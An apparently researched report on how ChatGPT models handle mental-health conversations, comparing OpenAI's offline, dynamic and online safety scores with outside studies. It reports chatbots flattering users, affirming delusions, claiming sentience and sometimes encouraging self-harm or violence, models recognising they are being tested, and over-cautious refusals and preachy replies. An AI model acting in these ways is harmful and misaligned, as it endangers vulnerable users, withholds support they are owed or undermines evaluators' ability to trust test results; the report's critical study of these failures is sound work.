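On mental health, GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly better than the October version in online measurements, though OpenAI had low statistical confidence in the difference. Offline tests had shown the opposite. On emotional reliance, both methods suggested a slight decline. The methods disagreed most clearly on GPT-5.1 Thinking, whose offline score for emotional reliance fell from 0.812 to 0.785 while online measurements showed an improvement with high confidence.

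Both results can be right, because the offline conversations are close to a worst case and most real ones are easier. Suppose 1% of sensitive conversations are as hard as those in the test. The old model fails in 5.6% of the hard ones and 1% of the rest, and the new model fails in 11.7% of the hard ones and 0.9% of the rest. The overall failure rate then falls from 1.05% to 1.01%, even though the new model is about twice as likely to fail in the hard cases. The offline result still matters because someone months into a delusional conversation is in one of those hard cases, where a bad response may do more damage.

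The other explanation is chance. If the old model gave an undesired response to one message in 100,000, a trial with a million messages would contain about ten. A new model with a 30% lower rate would produce about seven, and counts this small often differ by three by chance. To detect a 30% reduction reliably, OpenAI would need about 15 million messages for each model. That is a lot for a short trial, but less than 0.1% of the roughly 18 billion messages ChatGPT handled each week in late 2025.

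OpenAI could therefore have had fairly precise rates soon after each launch. It said it continues to measure these rates after release, partly to decide whether it needs further safeguards. But in the later system cards that mention online tests of the default models, OpenAI wrote only that it had seen no increase in undesired responses, and gave no rates.

### The scores since GPT-5.1

The table gives each default model's scores as OpenAI first published them. There was no GPT-5.4 Instant.

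| Model | Date of card | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | November 2025 | 0.883 | 0.945 | Fixed conversations |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | December 2025 | 0.995 | 0.938 | Fixed conversations |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | March 2026 | 0.985 | 0.992 | Simulated users |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | May 2026 | 0.999 | 0.963 | Simulated users |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | August 2026 | 0.991 | 0.989 | Simulated users |
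| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | August 2026 | 0.981 | 0.961 | Simulated users |

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2, reported that the new models had improved especially on self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance. But the Instant model's emotional reliance score fell by 0.7 points. Its mental health score was almost at the maximum, so the test was of little use for distinguishing between good models.

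OpenAI changed the test with its next release. The *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports mental health and emotional reliance only for "dynamic" conversations, in which a simulated user designed to be difficult replies to whatever the model writes and a grader checks every message from the model. The card no longer lists the two categories among the fixed tests, in which the model writes one response at the end of a prepared conversation.

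The new test is more realistic than the old one because the model continues from its own earlier answers instead of an older model's mistakes. But scores on the two tests are not comparable. The new score is the share of messages that comply with policy, so harmless early messages can raise the score of a conversation that ends badly. A model that handles 18 messages well and then goes along with a delusion in the last two scores 0.90. The old test graded only the final response and would have counted this conversation as a failure.

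A model with a high score can also produce violations in many conversations. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.901 on the matching test for self-harm. At that rate, a conversation with ten responses would have only a 35% chance of containing no violation if failures were independent. Failures probably cluster in a few conversations, so the real chance should be higher, but OpenAI has not published it.

#### The same model with different scores

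Even the dynamic scores are hard to compare from one card to the next. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.911 on self-harm in March, 0.924 in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) in May, and 0.816 in August. OpenAI explains that it scores the latest version of each older model and that its policies, graders and test conversations change over time. When both models were scored together in August, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.901, which was 0.085 higher than GPT-5.3 Instant, but comparing that 0.901 with GPT-5.3 Instant's March score would make the newer model look slightly worse.

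The dynamic tests also seem to be small. Failures on emotional reliance rose from 0.5% for GPT-5.3 Instant to 3.7% for GPT-5.5 Instant, but OpenAI found that the difference was not statistically significant. A difference that large would normally be significant with more than about 200 independent messages per model, so either OpenAI used very few conversations or a handful of them produced most of the failures. The changes in the emotional reliance column therefore don't show a trend in either direction.

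According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update on the models that took over in ChatGPT that August, the self-harm score fell significantly, from 0.967 for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant to 0.901 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which means that failures tripled. OpenAI released the model anyway and said it had seen no increase in undesired responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance during online tests. That is only mildly reassuring, since a small online test could easily miss an increase. OpenAI promised, as it had in March and May, to investigate the differences between its offline and online results.

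Self-harm has had the lowest dynamic score for every default model since GPT-5.2, although OpenAI has worked on it the longest. The mental health and emotional reliance scores have mostly stayed above 0.95, so the gains in these two areas, both new in October 2025, have largely held up on OpenAI's own tests.

#### The drop in GPT-5.5 Thinking

People who choose a reasoning model have had a less steady experience. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives dynamic scores for five generations, all measured in July for that card, so they offer the best available comparison over time.

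| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.753 | 0.857 | 0.904 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.975 | 0.953 | 0.955 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.977 |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 0.820 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.991 | 0.953 | 0.856 |

GPT-5.5 Thinking did worse than its predecessor on all three tests, and its failures on mental health rose from 1.5% to 18%. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.999 on mental health in May. The blogger thezvi noted at the time, in *GPT 5.5*, that GPT-5.5 Thinking showed no improvement on these tests and that they only check for policy violations. A new model can lose much of an earlier model's gains even when the company tests for this before every launch.

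For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also used deployment simulation, a method that falls between offline and online testing. It took a random sample of conversations with GPT-5.5, from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the last response in each. A grader then labelled the new responses. This method shows how a new model would handle ordinary traffic without exposing users to the model, but it can't show how they would have reacted.

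In this simulation, disallowed responses about mental health fell by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02% of all responses. On the dynamic test, which uses worst-case conversations, the failure rate fell by 95% between the same two models, from 18% to 0.9%. That test made the improvement look more than twice as large as it would be in everyday use. The 40% drop may be partly due to chance, because OpenAI compared several kinds of content at a lenient 10% significance threshold and didn't correct for the number of comparisons.

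The simulated rates are also absolute, unlike the percentage cuts of October 2025, and they are surprisingly high. In October, OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The simulated rates of disallowed responses about mental health are two or three times that. Disallowed responses can hardly outnumber the messages that would prompt them, so either the category covers much more than psychosis and mania, or many of the grader's labels are wrong. OpenAI warned that the labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour, so the fall in the rate is more informative than the rate itself.

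#### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reported that the model improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three dynamic tests. These results predate GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November.

Models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, which is a newer difficulty for evaluations. In simulated coding work, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 8.8% of tasks, compared with 2.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Astra also recognizes that a distressed user is simulated, it may behave better with that user than with a real one. The coding result doesn't show that this happens, but it is a reason for OpenAI to publish online rates alongside the dynamic scores.

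#### Tests for teenagers

In August 2026 OpenAI began publishing separate tests for users under 18, whom the March 2025 studies had left out. OpenAI's rules for these users are stricter. ChatGPT may not engage in romantic role-play with teenagers or present itself as a substitute for real relationships, and it should encourage them to contact parents, teachers or other trusted people when they seem to need support.

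GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.921 on emotional reliance under these rules, and GPT-5.5 Instant had scored 0.927, a difference OpenAI did not find significant. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six teenage categories, but it improved most on eating disorders and age-restricted or dangerous activities rather than emotional reliance.

### When a perfect score annoys users

GPT-5.2 Instant scored 1.000 for mental health on OpenAI's dynamic test in March 2026. Users also complained that the model treated them as patients. Data Phoenix's *GPT-5.3 Instant will hopefully stop telling users they are not broken* describes complaints about phrases such as "Take a breath" and unfounded assumptions about people's state of mind. Some users reportedly cancelled their subscriptions as a result.

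The test doesn't check for overreaction, so a model can score well on it and still draw these complaints. OpenAI said it had used such feedback to make GPT-5.3 Instant less preachy. That model scored 0.985 on the same test, slightly below GPT-5.2 Instant, and 0.911 on self-harm, down from 0.920. Such small differences may be noise, but the scores alone would have given OpenAI no reason to change the tone.

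By September OpenAI was also reporting on excessive caution. It compared how safely GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests with how helpful it was on legitimate ones, including sensitive requests that are easy to misread. OpenAI found that Astra did better on both, with fewer needless refusals and judgmental caveats. This partly fills the gap in its October 2025 reporting, but the comparison groups all kinds of sensitive requests together, so it doesn't show how often ChatGPT mistakes ordinary sadness for a crisis.

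### How safety summaries work

On 14 May 2026, OpenAI announced "safety summaries" to connect related conversations. For example, a person may mention despair in one conversation and ask an ambiguous question in another a few days later. The second conversation alone would give no reason for concern.

The system works in four steps:

1. When a conversation contains signs of a serious risk, a model trained for safety reasoning writes a short, factual note about them.
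2. OpenAI keeps the note for a limited time, separately from the memory that ChatGPT uses to personalize its answers.
3. If a later conversation raises a serious safety concern to which the note is relevant, ChatGPT receives it as context.
4. ChatGPT can then respond more cautiously, by calming the situation, withholding dangerous details or suggesting a safer alternative.

The notes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. Psychiatrists and psychologists from OpenAI's physician network advised on when to create them, how much earlier context matters, and how long the model should take it into account.

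The safeguard's list does not include emotional reliance or psychosis. Reliance in particular is easier to see across conversations than within one, since a single friendly evening chat is harmless but a hundred in a row, with fewer and fewer mentions of other people, may not be. OpenAI had reason to start with immediate danger, where a missed warning can lead to a death, but the safeguard does not directly address the pattern of heavy use that worried the researchers in March 2025.

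#### The reported gains

OpenAI tested the changes on conversations written to resemble high-risk situations, and measured how often the model gave the intended safe response.

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% better | 16% better |
| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% better | 52% better |

OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates or specify whether the gains are relative or in percentage points. Because no model can give a safe response more than 100% of the time, a relative gain of 50% means the starting rate was at most 67%, and a gain of 50 percentage points means it was at most 50%. Either way, ChatGPT gave the intended response in no more than two-thirds of these long conversations about suicide and self-harm before the update.

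In October 2025, OpenAI had estimated that its models were over 95% reliable in long conversations on the same subject. The new test is harder because it concentrates on cases where the danger becomes clear only gradually. The contrast shows how much measured reliability depends on which conversations a company chooses to test.

OpenAI also checked the quality of the notes in more than 4,000 evaluations, which may include several ratings of the same note. The notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy average could mean that about two-thirds of the ratings were one point short of perfect, or that about one in six gave the lowest possible score and the rest were perfect. OpenAI did not publish the distribution of scores or state whether clinicians or a language model did the rating.

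In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses written with and without the notes, which suggests that the notes don't spoil ordinary conversations. The French experiment showed that enjoying a chat isn't evidence of well-being, and the tests in OpenAI's later system cards don't measure well-being either.

### The privacy cost

A safety summary records that someone may be suicidal or violent, which is among the most sensitive information a company can hold. ChatGPT already stores conversations, so the summary may contain no new facts, but it adds a judgment and condenses into one sentence what was scattered over many pages. In its announcement, OpenAI did not say whether users can read, correct or delete the summaries, whether they can opt out, how long "a limited time" is, or who inside the company can see the summaries.

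ChatGPT's notes had an average accuracy of 4.34 out of 5, so some must contain errors. These errors matter more than a misreading in a single chat, where the user can explain or start again, because they persist. If ChatGPT wrongly notes that a novelist has expressed violent intentions, its answers could become more guarded for weeks, and the novelist would have no obvious way to find out why.

Another risk is that people who learn that ChatGPT keeps notes on signs of distress will stop mentioning suicidal thoughts, and then neither the notes nor an ordinary crisis response can help them.

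For suicide and self-harm, the benefit probably justifies a narrow, short-lived note, because it protects the user it describes. The case would be stronger if users could see the note and challenge it. A note about harm to others is harder to justify, because although it may protect a stranger, it treats the user as a suspect based on an automated reading of their messages. OpenAI has said it may explore similar methods for biological and cyber risks, where that problem would be greater and the notes would have no link to the user's own well-being.

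OpenAI has kept this approach. It tested GPT-6 Astra, with and without "safety context", on conversations in which no single message reveals that the user intends to harm themselves or others. Safety context is a safeguard that combines warning signs from separate conversations. OpenAI reported significant gains on all the tests.

### Trusted Contact

Trusted Contact, which can alert a user's chosen contact when there is a serious risk of self-harm, depends more directly on the user's consent. The staff review before each alert should prevent many false alarms, but it means strangers learn about a private crisis.

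The feature brings in another person, which improving ChatGPT's wording cannot do. But it works only if the user sets it up and has someone to choose. Many of the people most attached to ChatGPT may struggle to name anyone.

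## What outside researchers found when they tested ChatGPT

Researchers outside OpenAI can't see how ChatGPT responds to its users in general, but they can message it themselves, simulate users, or ask people to share past conversations. Most of their published work covers GPT-4o or GPT-5 as it was in 2025. The best outside evidence about a later model comes from an August 2026 test of GPT-5.4.

### Single messages

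*Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* reports a test by Columbia University researchers of three versions of ChatGPT: GPT-5 Auto (the paid default), GPT-4o (the previous paid default) and the free product. On 28 and 29 August 2025, five weeks before OpenAI's update, the researchers sent 158 messages to each version. Half expressed symptoms of psychosis, such as suspiciousness or grandiosity, and the rest were neutral messages of similar length and language. Two clinicians, working blind, rated each of the 474 answers as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate.

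Some answers were plainly bad. According to Columbia Magazine, when one person wrote that a "cosmic council" had appointed them to guide humanity, ChatGPT called this "a noble and weighty calling" and suggested setting up a council of Earth ambassadors.

All three versions did much worse on the psychotic messages than on the neutral ones. The odds of a less appropriate rating were 43 times as high for the free version, 14 times for GPT-4o and 9 times for GPT-5 Auto, according to NEI's *This Month in Psychopharmacology*. These odds ratios are larger than the ratios of failure rates. For example, if 5% of the answers to neutral messages fell short, about 70%, 43% and 32% of the answers to psychotic messages would have.

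The free version's result matters most because more people use it. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* adds that people at risk of psychosis may be disproportionately poor, and so less likely to pay for the better version.

Amandeep Jutla, one of the researchers, told The Washington Times (2026) that they had found no statistically meaningful difference between GPT-5 and GPT-4o, despite OpenAI's claims of improved safety. That is a fair challenge to OpenAI's August claims, but weak evidence that the two models were equally bad, because a simple comparison of 79 answers with 79 others would reliably detect only gaps of about 20 percentage points or more. The test also didn't cover the October version, which didn't exist yet.

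### Clinicians playing patients

At the end of November 2025, newspapers reported a test in which the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin of King's College London and a clinical psychologist played patients. Lawes reported for the broadcaster LBC that the characters included a suicidal teenager and a person with psychosis, and that the clinicians found ChatGPT-5 "affirmed, enabled and failed to challenge" delusional beliefs. OECD's *ChatGPT-5 Provides Unsafe Mental Health Advice, UK Study Finds* (2025) collects some of the coverage.

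Clinicians playing patients can follow up on an answer as a patient would, which isn't possible with a fixed list of messages. But a handful of role-played conversations is too few to estimate a failure rate, and the clinicians also judged the replies themselves. The label "ChatGPT-5" covers both the August and October versions, so the test is poor evidence about the update, even though the results came out eight weeks after it.

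### Simulated conversations of 20 turns

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 56 conversations in which another language model, Kimi K2, played the user. The 14 opening messages involved conspiracy theories, psychosis or mania, and pseudoscience. They tried each one with GPT-4o and GPT-5, both in the ordinary chat window and through the API, which lets software send messages to a model directly. Two research assistants graded every reply for good behaviours, such as pushing back, and bad ones, such as reinforcing a delusion, and rated the strength of each from 1 to 3.

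In the chat window, GPT-4o scored about three times as high as GPT-5 on bad behaviours. The two models referred users to outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's increased until near the end. GPT-5's pattern is better, since a user still talking about a delusion after 20 turns probably needs help more than at the start.

GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per reply, and it flattered users more often than it challenged them. In one conversation, the simulated user agreed to call a crisis line, then reported riding in an ambulance and arriving at the hospital while still typing to ChatGPT. ChatGPT responded positively throughout and did not point out that the story made little sense.

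The same models behaved differently in the chat window and through the API. GPT-4o referred people to help 40 times as often in the chat window as through the API. GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the chat window, though the gap was smaller. Researchers usually test through the API because it is cheaper, so their results may make GPT-4o look worse, and GPT-5 look better, than they are in the chat window.

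Kirgis and colleagues also compared their GPT-5 results from the API with results that co-author Sam Paech had obtained in mid-August using the same 14 openings. In August, bad behaviours outweighed good ones by roughly ten to one. By early October, good behaviours outweighed bad ones by a similar margin, although the model's name in the API hadn't changed. If the later tests used the version OpenAI released on 3 October, this reversal is the best independent support for the company's claim of a large improvement. GPT-5 graded its own replies in both tests, but the researchers' other main results were the same with human graders.

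In April 2026, researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London published a test of five models with one invented delusional user, 404 Media reported. GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini often reinforced the delusions, while GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude responded more safely, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Found to Reinforce Delusions and Encourage Harmful Behavior* (2026). OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 was an improvement, though a test with one persona is a narrow basis for ranking models.

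### Real conversations with people who became delusional

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot. Some answered a survey that the researchers advertised between September 2025 and January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support organization for such users, and some had already told their stories to journalists. The researchers left out logs with no sign of delusions.

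The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. About 81% of the conversations were with GPT-4o and 12% with GPT-5. The researchers used a Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, to label each message for 28 features.

| Feature | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot attributes grand significance to the user or their ideas | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
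| Chatbot summarizes what the user has said | 36.3% of chatbot messages |

The paper puts the share of chatbot messages with any kind of sycophancy at more than 80% in one place and more than 70% in another. Both figures overstate how often the chatbot reinforced a false belief, because they include ordinary summaries of what the user said, which a good listener would also give. The 37.5% figure is more relevant, because telling someone with a new theory of physics that it will change history is a direct way to strengthen a delusion of grandeur.

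In the logs, which cover ChatGPT and other chatbots, users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. Users expressed violent thoughts about others in 82 messages. The chatbots discouraged violence in only 16.7% of these cases and encouraged the thoughts in a third, though another passage in the paper gives 17%.

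Two researchers read every message that Gemini had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 85% of the flags for suicidal thoughts but only 62% of those for violent thoughts, even though Moore and colleagues had set a high threshold to avoid false alarms. OpenAI's estimates of rare crises depend on the same kind of labelling.

When either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation tended to last more than twice as long. This could mean that a chatbot's expressions of affection keep people talking, which would matter a great deal for emotional reliance. It could also mean that people with romantic feelings have more to say.

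### Newer models in the same conversations

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used the same corpus to test whether newer models would have done better. They took 589 excerpts, each up to 20 messages long, from the conversations of 18 of the users. They showed each model the conversation up to a user's message, collected its reply, and then moved on to the next message in the original conversation. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to judge the replies. OpenAI partly funded the work through a grant programme on mental health and AI.

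| Behaviour | Original replies | GPT-4o, tested again | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% |
| Delusional content | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Romantic or friendly attachment | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Facilitating harm | 11.7% | 6.7% | under 1% |

GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, yet it did much better when tested again. The researchers had picked excerpts in which the bad behaviour occurred, so the first column partly reflects GPT-4o's worst replies. Comparing the second and third columns is fairer, and still shows a 69% fall in delusional content. Even that may slightly overstate GPT-5.4's improvement, because the researchers chose excerpts in which GPT-4o had failed.

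GPT-5.4 also discouraged self-harm or violence in 63.2% of its replies in the relevant excerpts, compared with 25.0% of the original replies. The ideal figure is probably below 100%, since some messages in those excerpts may not need such a reply.

Delusional content fell by 2.6 percentage points when researchers asked GPT-5.4 to reason at greater length, but the change was within the margin of error. This doesn't support OpenAI's reason for routing sensitive messages to reasoning models.

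#### Longer conversations made replies worse

The researchers then added more of the original conversation before each excerpt. With 350 more messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. As the history grew, GPT-5.4's responses contained delusional content more often and discouraged violence less often.

Moore and colleagues found an effect of history length even after adjusting for the bad replies already in the history, which the model might imitate. Each additional 100 messages was associated with about 4 points more delusional content and 6 points more expressed attachment.

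*Tool or Companion?* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026) describes a related analysis of real chat logs. Users influenced the chatbot strongly but briefly, while its influence on them lasted longer. Delusions persisted mainly because the chatbot stayed consistent with its own earlier statements. If that finding holds, this test is harder than a new user's experience would be, as OpenAI's early offline tests were.

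The test has other limits. The researchers used the API, without ChatGPT's memory or its other safeguards. The only check they published of the labels against human judgments is from the earlier study, which used Gemini rather than GPT-5.1 to assign the labels. GPT-5.4 was never ChatGPT's default model, so the results may not describe the responses most users got.

### Heavy use and severe outcomes

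Futurism reported in an October 2026 headline that chatbots "Appear to Be Causing Serious Psychological Harms, New Research Finds". The article, by Harrison Dupré (2026), in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing*, describes a paper by Maurich Novelli and colleagues that reviews existing research and contains no new data.

Maurich Novelli and colleagues wrote that using chatbots for companionship and mental health support has been associated with "severe negative outcomes," citing three earlier works, two of them about companion apps rather than ChatGPT. They wrote that the risk is that AI amplifies existing vulnerabilities, not that it directly causes mental illness. They also cite a four-week randomized trial that linked trust in a chatbot to dependence, as Fang and colleagues did, so the review is not fully separate evidence from the March research.

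Another review collected 36 cases of mental health crises from 71 news articles, according to Open Forum's *AI chatbots and mental health*. According to the summary of the cases in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, many people had used a chatbot every day, some for hours, and ChatGPT and Character.AI came up most often. The crises followed anywhere from less than two days to months of use.

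Heavy use among these people doesn't show that heavy use is dangerous. Researchers would need to know how many equally heavy users came to no harm, and newspapers rarely report on them. ChatGPT may also come up often simply because so many people use it.

Researchers at Aarhus University in Denmark screened the medical records of nearly 54,000 patients with mental illness, Fortune (2026) reported. They found 38 patients, about 0.07%, whose chatbot use appeared to have had harmful consequences, according to Neuroscience News.

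This is about five times the rate Bergson and colleagues found at Vanderbilt, partly because the Vanderbilt team counted only psychosis. The Danish researchers stressed that they had not shown a direct causal link, according to NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns*.

The 19 self-selected chat logs show that GPT-4o could tell a delusional person for months that it was conscious and that their ideas were historic. A company can decide that its model shouldn't do this without knowing how common it is. But the logs, like the press accounts, can't show how common such conversations are or whether the chatbot caused the illness.

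### Why outside results look worse than OpenAI's

The most direct comparison is for GPT-5.4, which both OpenAI and outside researchers tested. In OpenAI's test with simulated users, 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's messages about mental health broke the rules. Moore and colleagues found delusional content in 13.0% of GPT-5.4's replies, even when it reasoned at length. The model versions were the same or similar, so most of the gap must come from something other than the version tested.

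Part of the difference comes from how a bad response is defined. The outside researchers counted a reply as delusional if it endorsed a delusion, claimed to have feelings, exaggerated the chatbot's abilities, or talked of awakening and consciousness. Some of these replies may comply with OpenAI's policy on mental health. The broader definition suits users who already believe that ChatGPT is alive, because a remark about its feelings can harm them. It would also count many harmless replies in a chat about science fiction as delusional.

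The outside test also made GPT-5.4 continue conversations mostly from GPT-4o's replies, while in OpenAI's test it continued from its own.

Outside researchers found that, in long conversations about suicide, models failed to discourage self-harm in 30 to 41% of cases. This conflicts with OpenAI's October 2025 estimate of over 95% reliability, but is much closer to what the company's May 2026 results imply about harder cases.

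The Columbia researchers' and OpenAI's findings about the August version of GPT-5 largely agree. The Columbia researchers found that it often responded badly to psychotic messages, and it scored 27% on mental health in a later OpenAI test. Conversation length can't explain the Columbia results, since each test consisted of one message.

Any score based on single replies can also miss harm that builds up gradually. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) points out that every reply may look benign while the conversation as a whole shows a person losing touch with reality. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* lists lost sleep, compulsive use and withdrawal from other people as harms that can occur even when the chatbot writes nothing overtly unsafe. These are the signs of emotional reliance. Outside researchers have tested how ChatGPT handles emotional reliance far less than how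 it handles delusions, and the closest they have come is the attachment scores in the table above.

### Whether ChatGPT has become too cautious

Outside tests offer little evidence that ChatGPT is now too cautious. The Columbia clinicians rated most answers to neutral messages as completely appropriate, so the August version did not treat ordinary messages as symptoms. But neutral messages are easier to answer well than a healthy person's joke about conspiracies or complaint about an awful week, which are the kinds of messages that users say trigger unwanted concern.

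In the replayed conversations, an automatic classifier labelled 5.4% of replies from all the tested models as refusals and 6.5% as disclaimers. Refusing to discuss a chatbot's supposed awakening with someone who is delusional may well be right. The 13.6% refusal rate in conversations about the feelings behind self-harm is more worrying, because under OpenAI's own rules ChatGPT should not merely turn a suicidal person away. That rate covers several companies' models, though, so ChatGPT's could be lower.

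Maurich Novelli and colleagues quote a user of another chatbot on how a refusal can feel: "it seems like you lost your last chance to talk to people". A refusal that a safety test counts as a success could hurt someone that isolated.

### The demand for published data

Critics, including former OpenAI safety lead Steven Adler, want the company to publish figures that outsiders can follow over time. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymized records of harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers and health authorities, and to publish safety experiments whatever the results.

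Kirgis and colleagues ask for notice of changes to a model and for an API that behaves like the chat window. They note that researchers have no practical way to test safety routing at scale, because it works only in ChatGPT. They argue that a safety result loses much of its value if the company can change the model the next day under the same name.

OpenAI did not address this demand when it responded to the clinicians' role-play. A spokesperson called the work "deeply important" and listed safety routing, break reminders and parental controls, iAfrica reported. The company has since paid for some outside research, including the test of GPT-5.4, and released a set of synthetic conversations about mental health. Outsiders cannot use either to check OpenAI's estimates from real traffic.

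Privacy is a good reason for OpenAI not to share the conversations themselves. Moore and colleagues also kept long excerpts private because they could not reliably remove identifying details. But OpenAI could publish the weekly rate of undesired responses, its detectors' error rates and the date of each model change without revealing anything about any user. It could also let an outside team run a fixed test on every new default model inside ChatGPT, with memory and routing switched on. The Columbia researchers have put their ratings online in a public dataset, *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, so others can check that part of the evidence.
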